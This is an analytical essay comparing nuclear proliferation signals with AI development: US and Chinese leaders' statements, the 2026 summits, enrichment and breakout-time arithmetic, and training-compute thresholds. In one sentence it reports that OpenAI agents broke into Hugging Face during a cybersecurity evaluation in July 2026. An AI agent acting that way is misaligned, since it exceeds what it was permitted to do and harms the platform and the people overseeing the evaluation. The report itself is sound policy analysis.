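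### What leaders and intelligence services notice

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used archives to find out which signs of an adversary's intentions officials relied on. The book covers British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American assessments of the Soviet Union under Carter and in Reagan's second term. Leaders gave great weight to vivid personal impressions, especially from private meetings, and to information that fitted their existing views. Intelligence services judged intentions mainly by the adversary's military forces, which they had the staff and training to count. Neither group consistently gave costly signals the importance theorists would expect.

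Neville Chamberlain's personal impression of Hitler was notoriously wrong. After their first meeting, in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon" to keep his word. Ronald Reagan's impressions of Mikhail Gorbachev were more accurate. After several meetings with him, Reagan said in Moscow in 1988 that his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to another era. American intelligence agencies were slower to change their minds, partly because Soviet forces had not yet shrunk much.

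Three cases are too few to show that every government works this way. But if the pattern holds for AI, a rival state's president and intelligence agencies may form different opinions of the same buildout, because the president may rely on a summit and the agencies on evidence about chips and models.

### Nuclear boasts and nuclear denials

On February 12, 2024, Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said on television that Iran had passed "all the thresholds of nuclear science and security". Levite and Dalton quote the comparison he then made with a car, which needs a chassis, an engine, a steering wheel and a gearbox. He said Iran had made the gearbox and the engine, but that each part had its own purpose. Salehi was claiming that Iran had the parts of a bomb, without admitting to any plan to assemble one.

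The next day Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, publicly asked Iran to tell him what it had. In May 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader, said that Iran would change its nuclear doctrine if its existence were in danger. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon, but that a long-standing taboo on discussing nuclear weapons in public had eroded there. They thought this had probably emboldened Iranians who wanted a bomb. The agencies were responding to a change in what officials would say publicly, rather than taking any one speaker literally.

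It is hard to tell how much alarm the statements caused on their own. According to Levite and Dalton, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Iran a threshold state because of how highly it had enriched its uranium, and Grossi also pointed to the uranium. Salehi's claim would have sounded like bluster without the stockpile.

Earlier leaders were more direct. In 1965 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then Pakistan's foreign minister, said that if India built a bomb, Pakistanis would get one too, even if they had to eat grass. Pakistan had no weapons program until Bhutto started one in 1972, soon after he became the country's leader. In 1974 the shah of Iran told a journalist that Iran would certainly have nuclear weapons, and sooner than people thought. Iranian officials quickly denied it, and the United States went on negotiating to sell Iran reactors, though a similar statement from the Islamic Republic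 would have caused a crisis.

Denials from countries that were building bombs did little to persuade American officials, who sometimes found it convenient to accept them anyway. In August 1977 President Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to test a nuclear device. Two months later Prime Minister John Vorster said he was not aware of any such promise, and South Africa went on to build six bombs. In 1982 President Reagan sent the diplomat Vernon Walters to confront Pakistan's ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, with intelligence about the enrichment plant at Kahuta. Zia denied that Pakistan was seeking a bomb. Walters reported that Zia either did not know about the work or was a "superb and patriotic liar", but American aid to Pakistan continued.

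South Africa and Pakistan gave false assurances about their nuclear programs, while Iraq's assurance in 2002 was true. Washington doubted all three, so its doubts did not help it tell the true assurance from the false ones.

### AI statements from 2017 to mid-2026

Vladimir Putin made the best-known claim about AI and power on September 1, 2017, when he told Russian students that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." He added that a monopoly would be undesirable and that Russia would share its knowledge, as it did with nuclear technology. People who quote the first remark usually leave out the second. The statement was also a poor indicator of Russia's AI capabilities, since the country has never come close to leading in the field.

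That July, China's State Council had published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The plan's goal is for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It includes military uses of AI and the sharing of technology between civilian and military organizations. Its sales targets include more than 10 trillion yuan, about $1.5 trillion at the time, for AI and related industries by 2030.

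In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the closest any official American body had come to describing AI in the language of a weapons program. But the commission cannot start such a program, and its recommendation was not binding.

In January 2025, three days after returning to office, President Trump issued an order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance". Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* quotes the order's purposes as "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The order led to *America's AI Action Plan* that July. In it, the administration described "a race to achieve global dominance" and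 said the country with the largest AI ecosystem would gain "broad economic and military benefits". In his introduction, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program in which the Department of Energy uses federal data and supercomputers to build AI for science. In his order, he called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He was comparing the scale of the effort, and the work was mostly scientific research, but the department also maintains America's nuclear weapons. The next month, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order meant to stop states from regulating AI in their own ways, Trump wrote that AI leadership would promote "dominance across many domains".

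The choice of words can depend on the reader. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that begins with the claim that the United States "continues to lead the world" in AI (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). In a public fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), White House officials wrote that the country should continue "to dominate globally". A foreign analyst who read only the fact sheet would have seen a more aggressive phrase than the one with legal force.

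Chinese leaders have mostly spoken of cooperation, while state media also promote the country's strength. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that "human wisdom and international consensus" should guide AI. In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*, Chen and Gu (2026) quote him alongside praise for Kimi K3, which they describe as the world's largest open-source model.

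### "Super intelligence" and the Shenzhen meeting

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. Three days later, on September 29, Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

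Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" changed only the name. Superintelligence normally means AI far beyond human ability, so taken literally, the order would be among the most alarming announcements a government could make. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to write a legal definition. *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico's explanation that he was trying to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development", which suggests that the intended audience was American.

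At least one Chinese scholar, Jiang Yuhao, treated the order as a matter of terminology. He argued that a new name would not solve AI's economic problems, such as the lack of productivity gains outside the technology industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). His view may not reflect the Chinese government's. The order has also made American statements harder to interpret, since an official who mentions "super intelligence" may mean an ordinary chatbot.

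On November 16, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an article on what could happen in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration in AI's abilities. Some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the article warned that an AI system might come to pursue aims its makers did not expect, and that this might put humanity's existence at risk. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on this risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article may express only the journal's view, and it does not call for slower development. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", a step toward the kind of acceleration the article warned about.

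Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which gives China's account, reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also opposed global rules that might stifle AI during the visit, and that the Chinese foreign ministry did not describe any specific safety mechanism the leaders had agreed on.

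American officials described a more definite result. On November 20 Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". The same day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying first that the commitment covered "any military decisions" and then that it covered only a "major military operation". The second version is much narrower, and Xinhua's account of the meeting contains neither.

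The US and Chinese governments have been more precise before. In November 2024, both reported that Presidents Xi and Biden had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Because both governments published the same commitment, each can at least hold the other to its wording.

The meeting also fits Yarhi-Milo's account of leaders who trust their personal impressions. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of a "very special relationship" with Xi and that the two held hands and briefly hugged. Yet that Monday the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centers. Bessent said that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. He also credited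 Trump with taking a "very firm line" on chips, so the contrast was not simply between a friendly president and wary agencies.

### Whether talk of supremacy is a warning sign

Talk of leading the world in AI is too common to be a strong warning sign. In 2021 the British government published a plan to make Britain a "global AI superpower". South Korea wants to be one of the top three AI powers, the United Arab Emirates wants to be among the leading nations by 2031, and the European Commission wants Europe to be a global leader. Hardly anyone regards these goals as threats. Because such talk accompanies so many harmless buildouts, its likelihood ratio cannot be far above 1.

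Much of the leaders' talk about AI concerns markets. *The intelligent economy* (2026), published in the Chinese party newspaper People's Daily a week after the Shenzhen meeting, presents AI as a source of economic growth and describes smart cars, factory robots and driverless mining trucks. American officials also want foreign customers to buy American technology. A company that dominates a market may still give its government power over other countries, as American chipmakers do, but wanting to dominate a market is ordinary in business.

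Leaders spoke less openly about nuclear weapons than they do about AI because governments were ashamed to want a bomb, or at least afraid of the consequences of saying so. Most countries had promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build one, so an official who hinted at a bomb contradicted his government's own position, and people paid attention. No comparable promise makes it embarrassing to want AI supremacy, and American presidents have stated that goal in executive orders.

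Claims of AI supremacy can still alarm a rival. According to People's Daily Online, American intelligence agencies wrote in their 2026 threat assessment that China aims to surpass the United States and become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. China's 2017 plan sets the same target date but does not name the United States as a country to surpass. The British or South Korean government could have set the same goal for itself, but the agencies treated it as evidence of hostile intent, probably because the United States and China distrust each other.

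In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Yarhi-Milo would expect an intelligence chief to focus on capabilities in this way. But the first danger Chen listed was to the party's own political security, from AI-generated rumors and propaganda.

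More specific statements would be better warning signs. Few governments building AI for harmless purposes would say they planned to use it to find a rival's missile submarines or force the rival to give up territory. None of the official documents quoted above contains such a threat, though their references to military benefits and dominance do not rule one out. A change in what officials are willing to say would also matter, as it did in Iran. If leaders who had talked for years about growth and exports began to discuss how to disarm an enemy, analysts should take notice even before any new data center appeared.

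### Mueller on overselling AGI

In the essay collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller advises the country that leads the AI race to avoid "overselling the game-changing military and coercive potential of AGI" when its rival feels insecure. Mueller reasons that leaders' beliefs about AGI affect stability more than its actual capabilities do. A rival that expects to lose everything might consider a preventive attack.

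Mueller lists four powers that AGI's advocates have claimed for it: weapons that nobody can defend against, near-perfect defenses against a nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate an enemy's political system. The weapons and defenses are the most dangerous to advertise, because together they would leave a rival unable to retaliate. Fearon, writing in the same collection, thinks AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect shield. If he is right, boasting about these capabilities could frighten a rival even though AGI will never provide them.

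In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, though the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles. His boasts added to American fears of a "missile gap", and the United States built up its own force until the Soviet Union was further behind than before. Khrushchev was bluffing from weakness, while Mueller's advice is for the country in the lead, but in either position a boast can provoke the response the speaker least wants.

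The advice is difficult to follow because, as Mueller puts it, the American government has a "relatively small voice". Companies and individuals have strong reasons to make dramatic claims about AGI, since these attract investment. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called superintelligence the "most powerful weapon" people will ever have developed. He later started an investment fund that bets on AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in a 2024 essay that a coalition of democracies should "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that cooperate. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) spreads such claims further by citing private laboratories' belief that they are close to superintelligence as a reason for the government to get involved.

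Foreign governments presumably know that companies exaggerate to raise money. But they can't dismiss every claim, because the same companies build the models and sell some of them to armed forces. A statement in a company's investor filings is more credible than one in an interview, because investors can sue if it is misleading. Filings are also likely to include risks that promoters leave out.

Mueller's explanation also understates governments' responsibility. Washington can't stop company executives from talking about military superiority, but it chose to use the word "dominance" in its own orders and to rename the whole technology "super intelligence". The government and the companies now sound much alike. If officials were more careful, Chinese analysts could more easily dismiss the remaining boasts as salesmanship.

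### Whether statements of restraint reassure

Promises of restraint probably reassure a rival less than boasts alarm it. Mueller argues that foreign audiences focus on words and actions that fit their suspicions, and that actions outweigh words when the two conflict. A rival that expects the worst will remember "dominance" and treat "human control" as public relations. The bias works the other way for a friendly audience, which may be why few Americans worry about Britain's plan to be an AI superpower.

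A rival also has practical reasons for this caution. A government that wrongly believes a promise may be defenseless later, while wrongly doubting one mostly wastes money and goodwill. Doubt can also start an arms race or a war, so it is not always the safer mistake, but governments can more easily overlook those dangers.

Some statements in nuclear history did reassure other countries, usually because the speaker backed them up with actions. China has promised since its first test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Many American officials have doubted the promise, but for decades China gave it some credibility by keeping a small arsenal poorly suited to a first strike. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. Western governments could check his promise by watching the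 tanks leave.

Chinese and American promises about AI are much harder to check. A government can formally keep a person in charge of a weapon while that person approves whatever the machine recommends, and an outsider could not tell this from real human control. Both governments also have reasons to make the promise that are unrelated to each other's fears. According to *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026), the Chinese Communist Party wants to control AI to protect its own rule. American officials face voters who worry about the technology.

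The *Qiushi* article may be better evidence of what Chinese officials believe than Xi's remarks to Trump, because the journal is meant to instruct party members and its writers have less need to impress Americans. Officials who sincerely think AI could threaten human survival have a reason to be cautious even if they don't trust Washington. But that belief could also make an American lead more frightening to them, which might lead China to go faster.

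## Technical thresholds: uranium enrichment and computing power

Inspectors can check how highly a country has enriched its uranium without relying on its government's statements. They wipe surfaces inside a plant with cotton swabs, and a laboratory measures the enrichment of particles too small to see. In January 2023 the IAEA found particles enriched to 83.7 percent at Fordow, well above the 60 percent that Iran had declared. Iran called this an unintended fluctuation.

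Governments and researchers have looked for a comparable number for AI. They usually choose training compute, the total number of floating-point operations in a training run, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written it into their rules. Whether it can serve as a warning to rivals depends on how closely it resembles the enrichment level, which is informative for physical reasons.

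### From ore to bomb material

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope bomb makers need. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Most power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapon designers generally want about 90 percent.

Mills crush the ore and extract a concentrate called yellowcake. A conversion plant turns this into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warmed. Operators feed the gas into centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast. The heavier molecules drift toward the wall, leaving the gas near the center richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, operators connect many in a cascade, which passes the richer gas forward and the poorer gas back. The plant produces a small amount of enriched product and a much larger amount of depleted waste, called tails.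 To make a bomb, chemists must then turn the product into metal.

Most of the effort in enriching uranium comes early. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 of them are uranium-235. The plant has to remove 965 of the other atoms to reach 20 percent uranium-235, and only about 27 more to reach 90 percent.

### Separative work and breakout time

Engineers measure this effort in separative work units, or SWU. Let F, P and T be the masses of feed, product and tails in kilograms, and f, p and t the fraction of uranium-235 in each. No uranium disappears along the way, which gives the amount of feed a plant needs:

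**F = P × (p − t) / (f − t)**

The work then depends on a value function, V, which is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as a mixture gets purer in either direction:

**V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))**

**separative work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)**

The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as the amount sufficient for a first bomb. To make that much at 90 percent uranium-235 from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, a plant needs 5,456 kilograms of feed and discards 5,431 kilograms of tails at 0.3 percent. The work required is the mass of the product times its value function, V, plus the same figure for the tails, minus the same figure for the feed. V is 1.7578 for the product, 5.7713 for the tails and 4.8689 for the feed, so the work is 44 + 31,345 − 26,566, or about 4,823 separative work units (SWU).

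The same formulas show how much work remains if the plant starts with uranium it has already enriched. The last column assumes a plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year, about what 5,500 of Iran's first-generation centrifuges would provide.

| Starting material | Kilograms needed | Share of the work already done | SWU remaining | Days to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,456 | 0% | 4,823 | 352 |
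| 5% | 477 | 71% | 1,389 | 101 |
| 20% | 114 | 90% | 462 | 34 |
| 60% | 38 | 98% | 113 | 8 |

The days are breakout times, which come from one division:

**breakout time = separative work remaining / separative work the plant can do per unit of time**

A country that has enriched enough uranium for a bomb to 20 percent has done nine tenths of the work of enriching it to 90 percent, the level typically used in weapons. Even reactor fuel, at 5 percent, has had more than two thirds of that work done.

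These times are approximate. The IAEA's 25 kilograms counts only the uranium-235, so a country would need about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which would add 11 percent to each time. Operators may also need days or weeks to rearrange their cascades. A country with plenty of material can finish sooner by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails. If it starts with 44 kilograms at 60 percent instead of 38, and leaves tails at 20 percent, the remaining work drops from 113 to 56 SWU, which takes four days.

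Iran moved down this table in about a decade. It began enriching to nearly 20 percent in 2010. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, it accepted limits of 3.67 percent enrichment and a small stockpile, which American officials designed to keep its breakout time at a year or more. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran exceeded the enrichment limit in 2019, returned to 20 percent in January 2021 and reached 60 percent that April. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent when Israel attacked in June 2025. That is enough for ten bombs at 44 kilograms each, and the modest plant in the example could have finished enriching all of it in about six weeks.

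The enrichment level is also evidence of purpose. Uranium at 5 percent can fuel a power reactor, and some research reactors use fuel just below 20 percent. Iran said it needed such fuel when it began enriching to that level in 2010. A country can therefore do most of the enrichment work for a bomb while offering a civilian explanation. Levite and Dalton write that few legitimate peaceful uses exist above 20 percent, and that Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium had no plausible commercial purpose. Enrichment to 60 percent has a high likelihood ratio as a warning sign because hardly any harmless program does it.

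Iran's uranium stockpile is stronger evidence of hedging than of a decision to build a weapon. Iran may have wanted it partly as a bargaining chip, and American intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that Iran was not making a weapon. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not clearly prohibit such a stockpile. It forbids members without nuclear weapons to "manufacture" them but does not define the word, and safeguards do not forbid a country to stockpile weapons-usable material that it declares.

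### What breakout time leaves out

Fissile material is only one of the five attributes that Levite and Dalton look for in a threshold state. The other four are weaponization (building a working warhead), delivery vehicles, militarization (which includes command procedures, training, maintenance and checks on personnel), and policy and strategy. Levite and Dalton warn that judging a country by its fissile material alone is simple but can be very misleading.

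When the Soviet Union and the United States discovered South Africa's nuclear test site in 1977, the country had not yet produced any highly enriched uranium. Measured by breakout time, it was still some way from a bomb, but it was already preparing a place to test one. A country may also have plenty of near-weapons-grade uranium but no warhead small enough for its missiles, in which case it could set off a device well before it could deliver one.

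Breakout time also assumes that a government would race openly to build a bomb. It might instead proceed in secret, which specialists call sneak-out. Levite and Dalton presume this would take longer but think outsiders would find it extremely difficult to estimate how much longer. They add that no international body has a formal mandate to assess warhead or missile work, since the IAEA's job is limited to nuclear material and related activities. Other governments therefore have to rely on intelligence to assess that work.

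### Training as enrichment

An appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the fullest comparison between computing power and uranium. Miners and mills turn uranium ore into yellowcake, which plants enrich to a low or high level. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models that may or may not reach a given capability. Both processes are slow and costly, and outsiders could in principle monitor them. Chips may be easier to control at the source, because a single company carries out some steps in chipmaking, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

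Sastry and colleagues admit several flaws in the comparison. Chips carry out training and are not transformed by it, so a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data center is more like an enrichment plant. A capable model has far more uses than highly enriched uranium. Chips are also harder to detect at a border than uranium because they are not radioactive. Nothing in nuclear history resembles the release of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which anyone with suitable hardware can then use.

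If chips are centrifuges, floating-point operations correspond to separative work. Both are amounts of work that a plant does at a certain rate, and the formula for training time has the same form as the one for breakout time:

**training time = total FLOP / (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization)**

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they run below their maximum speed. Utilization is the share of that maximum they achieve in practice. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. At 40 percent utilization, the chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

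| Chips | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

The bottom row is optimistic, because utilization tends to fall as more chips have to work together. Still, a rival that knew the number of chips could estimate how soon a developer might finish a run of a given size, just as it can estimate a breakout time from the number of centrifuges.

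The estimate would mean much less than the one for uranium, however. A bomb needs roughly 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Lawmakers picked the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and no particular ability appears at that point. A rival that has calculated the 29 days still has to find out what the finished model can do.

### What the legal thresholds trigger

Governments base thresholds on training compute because developers can calculate it before they train a model, as Belfield explained in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Regulating models by their dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but developers often discover those capabilities only after training a model or even after releasing it. A compute threshold also exempts small developers, who cannot afford to cross it.

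| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers now |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the European Commission, safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity measures |
| United States, executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Nothing, since President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
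| California, Senate Bill 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | A public report on each new model and reports of serious safety incidents to the state |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar duties from January 2027 |

In the European Union, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The law presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer can contest this, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaches a year later. The revoked American order required developers to tell the federal government about their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. In California, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic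 risks.

These laws are meant to make products safer, and crossing their thresholds is legal everywhere. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10²⁵ FLOP, most of which power ordinary chatbots and other commercial services. If nearly every leading commercial developer crosses a threshold, crossing it has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Uranium enriched to 60 percent is alarming because harmless programs don't produce it, and no training-compute threshold excludes harmless programs in the same way.

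European rules cover American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe, so the European Commission can learn about foreign models, and anyone can read what developers publish under California law. But these laws do not entitle the American or Chinese government to reports on the other country's training runs.

### A fixed line and a falling requirement

Better technology will not reduce the 4,823 SWU in the earlier example, because the amounts and enrichment levels of the feed, product and tails determine the separative work. Centrifuges have made that work cheaper by using a small fraction of the electricity that the gaseous diffusion plants of the 1940s needed, and skilled designers can make a bomb with less than 25 kilograms.

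In AI, researchers keep reducing the work itself. They find better model designs, better data and better training methods, so a given capability takes fewer operations each year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated the improvement at about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, the compute needed after a number of years is:

**compute needed later = compute needed now / 6^years**

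After two years, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP takes one thirty-sixth as much, or 2.8 × 10²⁴. The compute required falls below the European threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months. At the two-year point, the 100,000 chips that once needed 29 days could do the job in 19 hours, or 2,800 chips could do it in 29 days. The smaller cluster would draw less than 4 megawatts, probably too little for analysts to spot with satellite images.

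The rate is uncertain because it depends on which models researchers compare, and one wasteful training run can make later models look unusually efficient. At threefold a year, closer to some earlier estimates, the same capability would still take 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years, just above the European threshold. Either rate makes a fixed threshold obsolete within a few years. Sastry and colleagues recommended that regulators review such thresholds at least annually.

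Reviewing these thresholds is hard because regulators may want to move them in either direction. Belfield wrote that the 10²⁶ threshold should rise over time so that it would cover only a few models at the frontier. But a government worried about a specific danger, such as help with designing a biological weapon, would have to lower the threshold as training became more efficient. A rival likewise needs to know who is doing the largest runs to judge who is ahead, and how little compute the danger now requires to judge whether a program has become dangerous.

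Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published on December 4. The revoked American order would therefore not have covered several of the most capable models in the world.

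Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned the same day that the regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that relying on this threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. OpenAI agents broke into the platform in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation, as METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June, and McCandlish expects this to affect his own company more than most because he thinks it trains models more efficiently.

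A rival could not have worked this out from outside. McCandlish said that people generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. An analyst who estimated the size of Anthropic's training runs from its chips would have overestimated it, and one who inferred capability from the runs' true size would have underestimated the models. These errors are in opposite directions, but they would not necessarily cancel out.

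The disclosure has alarmed some people who hoped to base international agreements on monitoring large data centers. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, opens by calling it "really bad news" for such proposals, since unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest. He guessed that one of them, Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that recent improvements might have cut the requirement for an equally strong model to 10²⁶. If these guesses are right, the threshold would still cover an equally strong model trained today, but after another year of sixfold progress such a model would fall below it.

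### Computing power after training

More computing can now improve a model's abilities during use as well as during training. Since late 2024, developers have sold models that work through a problem at length before answering, and these models can solve more problems when they work longer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that the laws then in preparation largely assumed that progress would come from larger pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of a training run. Companies were already turning to computing during use instead. California's lawmakers partly addressed this by counting later rounds of training toward the 10²⁶-operation threshold, but they did not include the computing used to run the model for customers.

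The same model may fail at a task with a little computing and succeed with a lot, which undermines the idea that a model has a single level of capability in the way that a batch of uranium has a single level of enrichment. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) note in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, that this makes it harder to know what a model can do. A rival would have to know both how the developer trained the model and how much computing the user could use on each question. An intelligence agency with its own data center might get far more out of a commercial model than ordinary customers do.

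A larger difference from the nuclear case is that AI models can be copied. A country that wants a second kilogram of enriched uranium has to do the separative work again or take the uranium from someone else. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. Hickey (2024) observes in *The GPT Dilemma* that such small files make it easier to transfer or steal a model without detection. A thief who copies the model gets the result of the entire training run, while the original owner keeps it too.

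A state can therefore have a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train without performing that much computation itself, by stealing the weights or downloading an open-weight model. Its breakout time for that model would be the time needed to copy a file. Sastry and colleagues note that published science has often not been enough to build a nuclear weapon, because the builder still needs fissile material. Someone with moderate skill and a capable model's weights can use the model without having to train it, although running it on a large scale still takes chips.

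### Converting a civilian model to military use

Building a nuclear weapon is a separate stage that gives rivals more signs to look for, but much of that stage may have no equivalent in AI. Levite and Dalton's five attributes help show which parts do.

| Attribute | In a nuclear program | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | A capable model, whether trained, stolen or downloaded |
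| Weaponization | A warhead built around the nuclear core | Further training and testing for a military task |
| Delivery vehicles | Missiles or aircraft | A network connection for a cyberattack, or drones, sensors and other equipment |
| Militarization | Command procedures, training and security | Trained users, doctrine and links to command systems |
| Policy and strategy | A plan to hold the option in reserve and use it politically | A plan to turn commercial models and chips to military use |

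Hickey uses the term "convertibility costs" for the difficulty of turning a civilian capability into a military one. The two uses are easier to tell apart when conversion is harder or slower. The AI model itself is easy to convert. Pretraining, which gives a model broad knowledge, is expensive, but fine-tuning, the further training that suits it to a task, needs much less data and computing. A model that recognizes objects in photographs could be fine-tuned to look for an enemy's missiles in satellite images. An inspector who saw the fine-tuning data could learn a lot about the owner's purpose, but rivals are unlikely to show each other that data.

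The costs are higher for equipment. Hickey rates military hardware as the part of an AI system whose purpose is easiest to recognize, and algorithms as the hardest. A model might predict a missile's path, but a state still needs an interceptor to stop it. Hardware's limits are also more obvious than a general model's, which can even reassure a rival. In Hickey's example, Vladimir Putin supported American plans in 2009 for the Aegis missile defense system, which could stop short- and medium-range missiles but would do little against Russia's long-range ones.

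Hickey also proposes a conversion rate, the percentage improvement in military capability that results from a 1 percent improvement in civilian models. If the rate is close to 1, a rival has reason to fear every commercial advance. In 2024 Hickey judged the rate to be low because models were too unreliable for many military tasks, and armed forces had to test them at length and retrain their personnel. Models have improved greatly since then, but institutions may not have kept pace. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mostly on how well they assimilate it.

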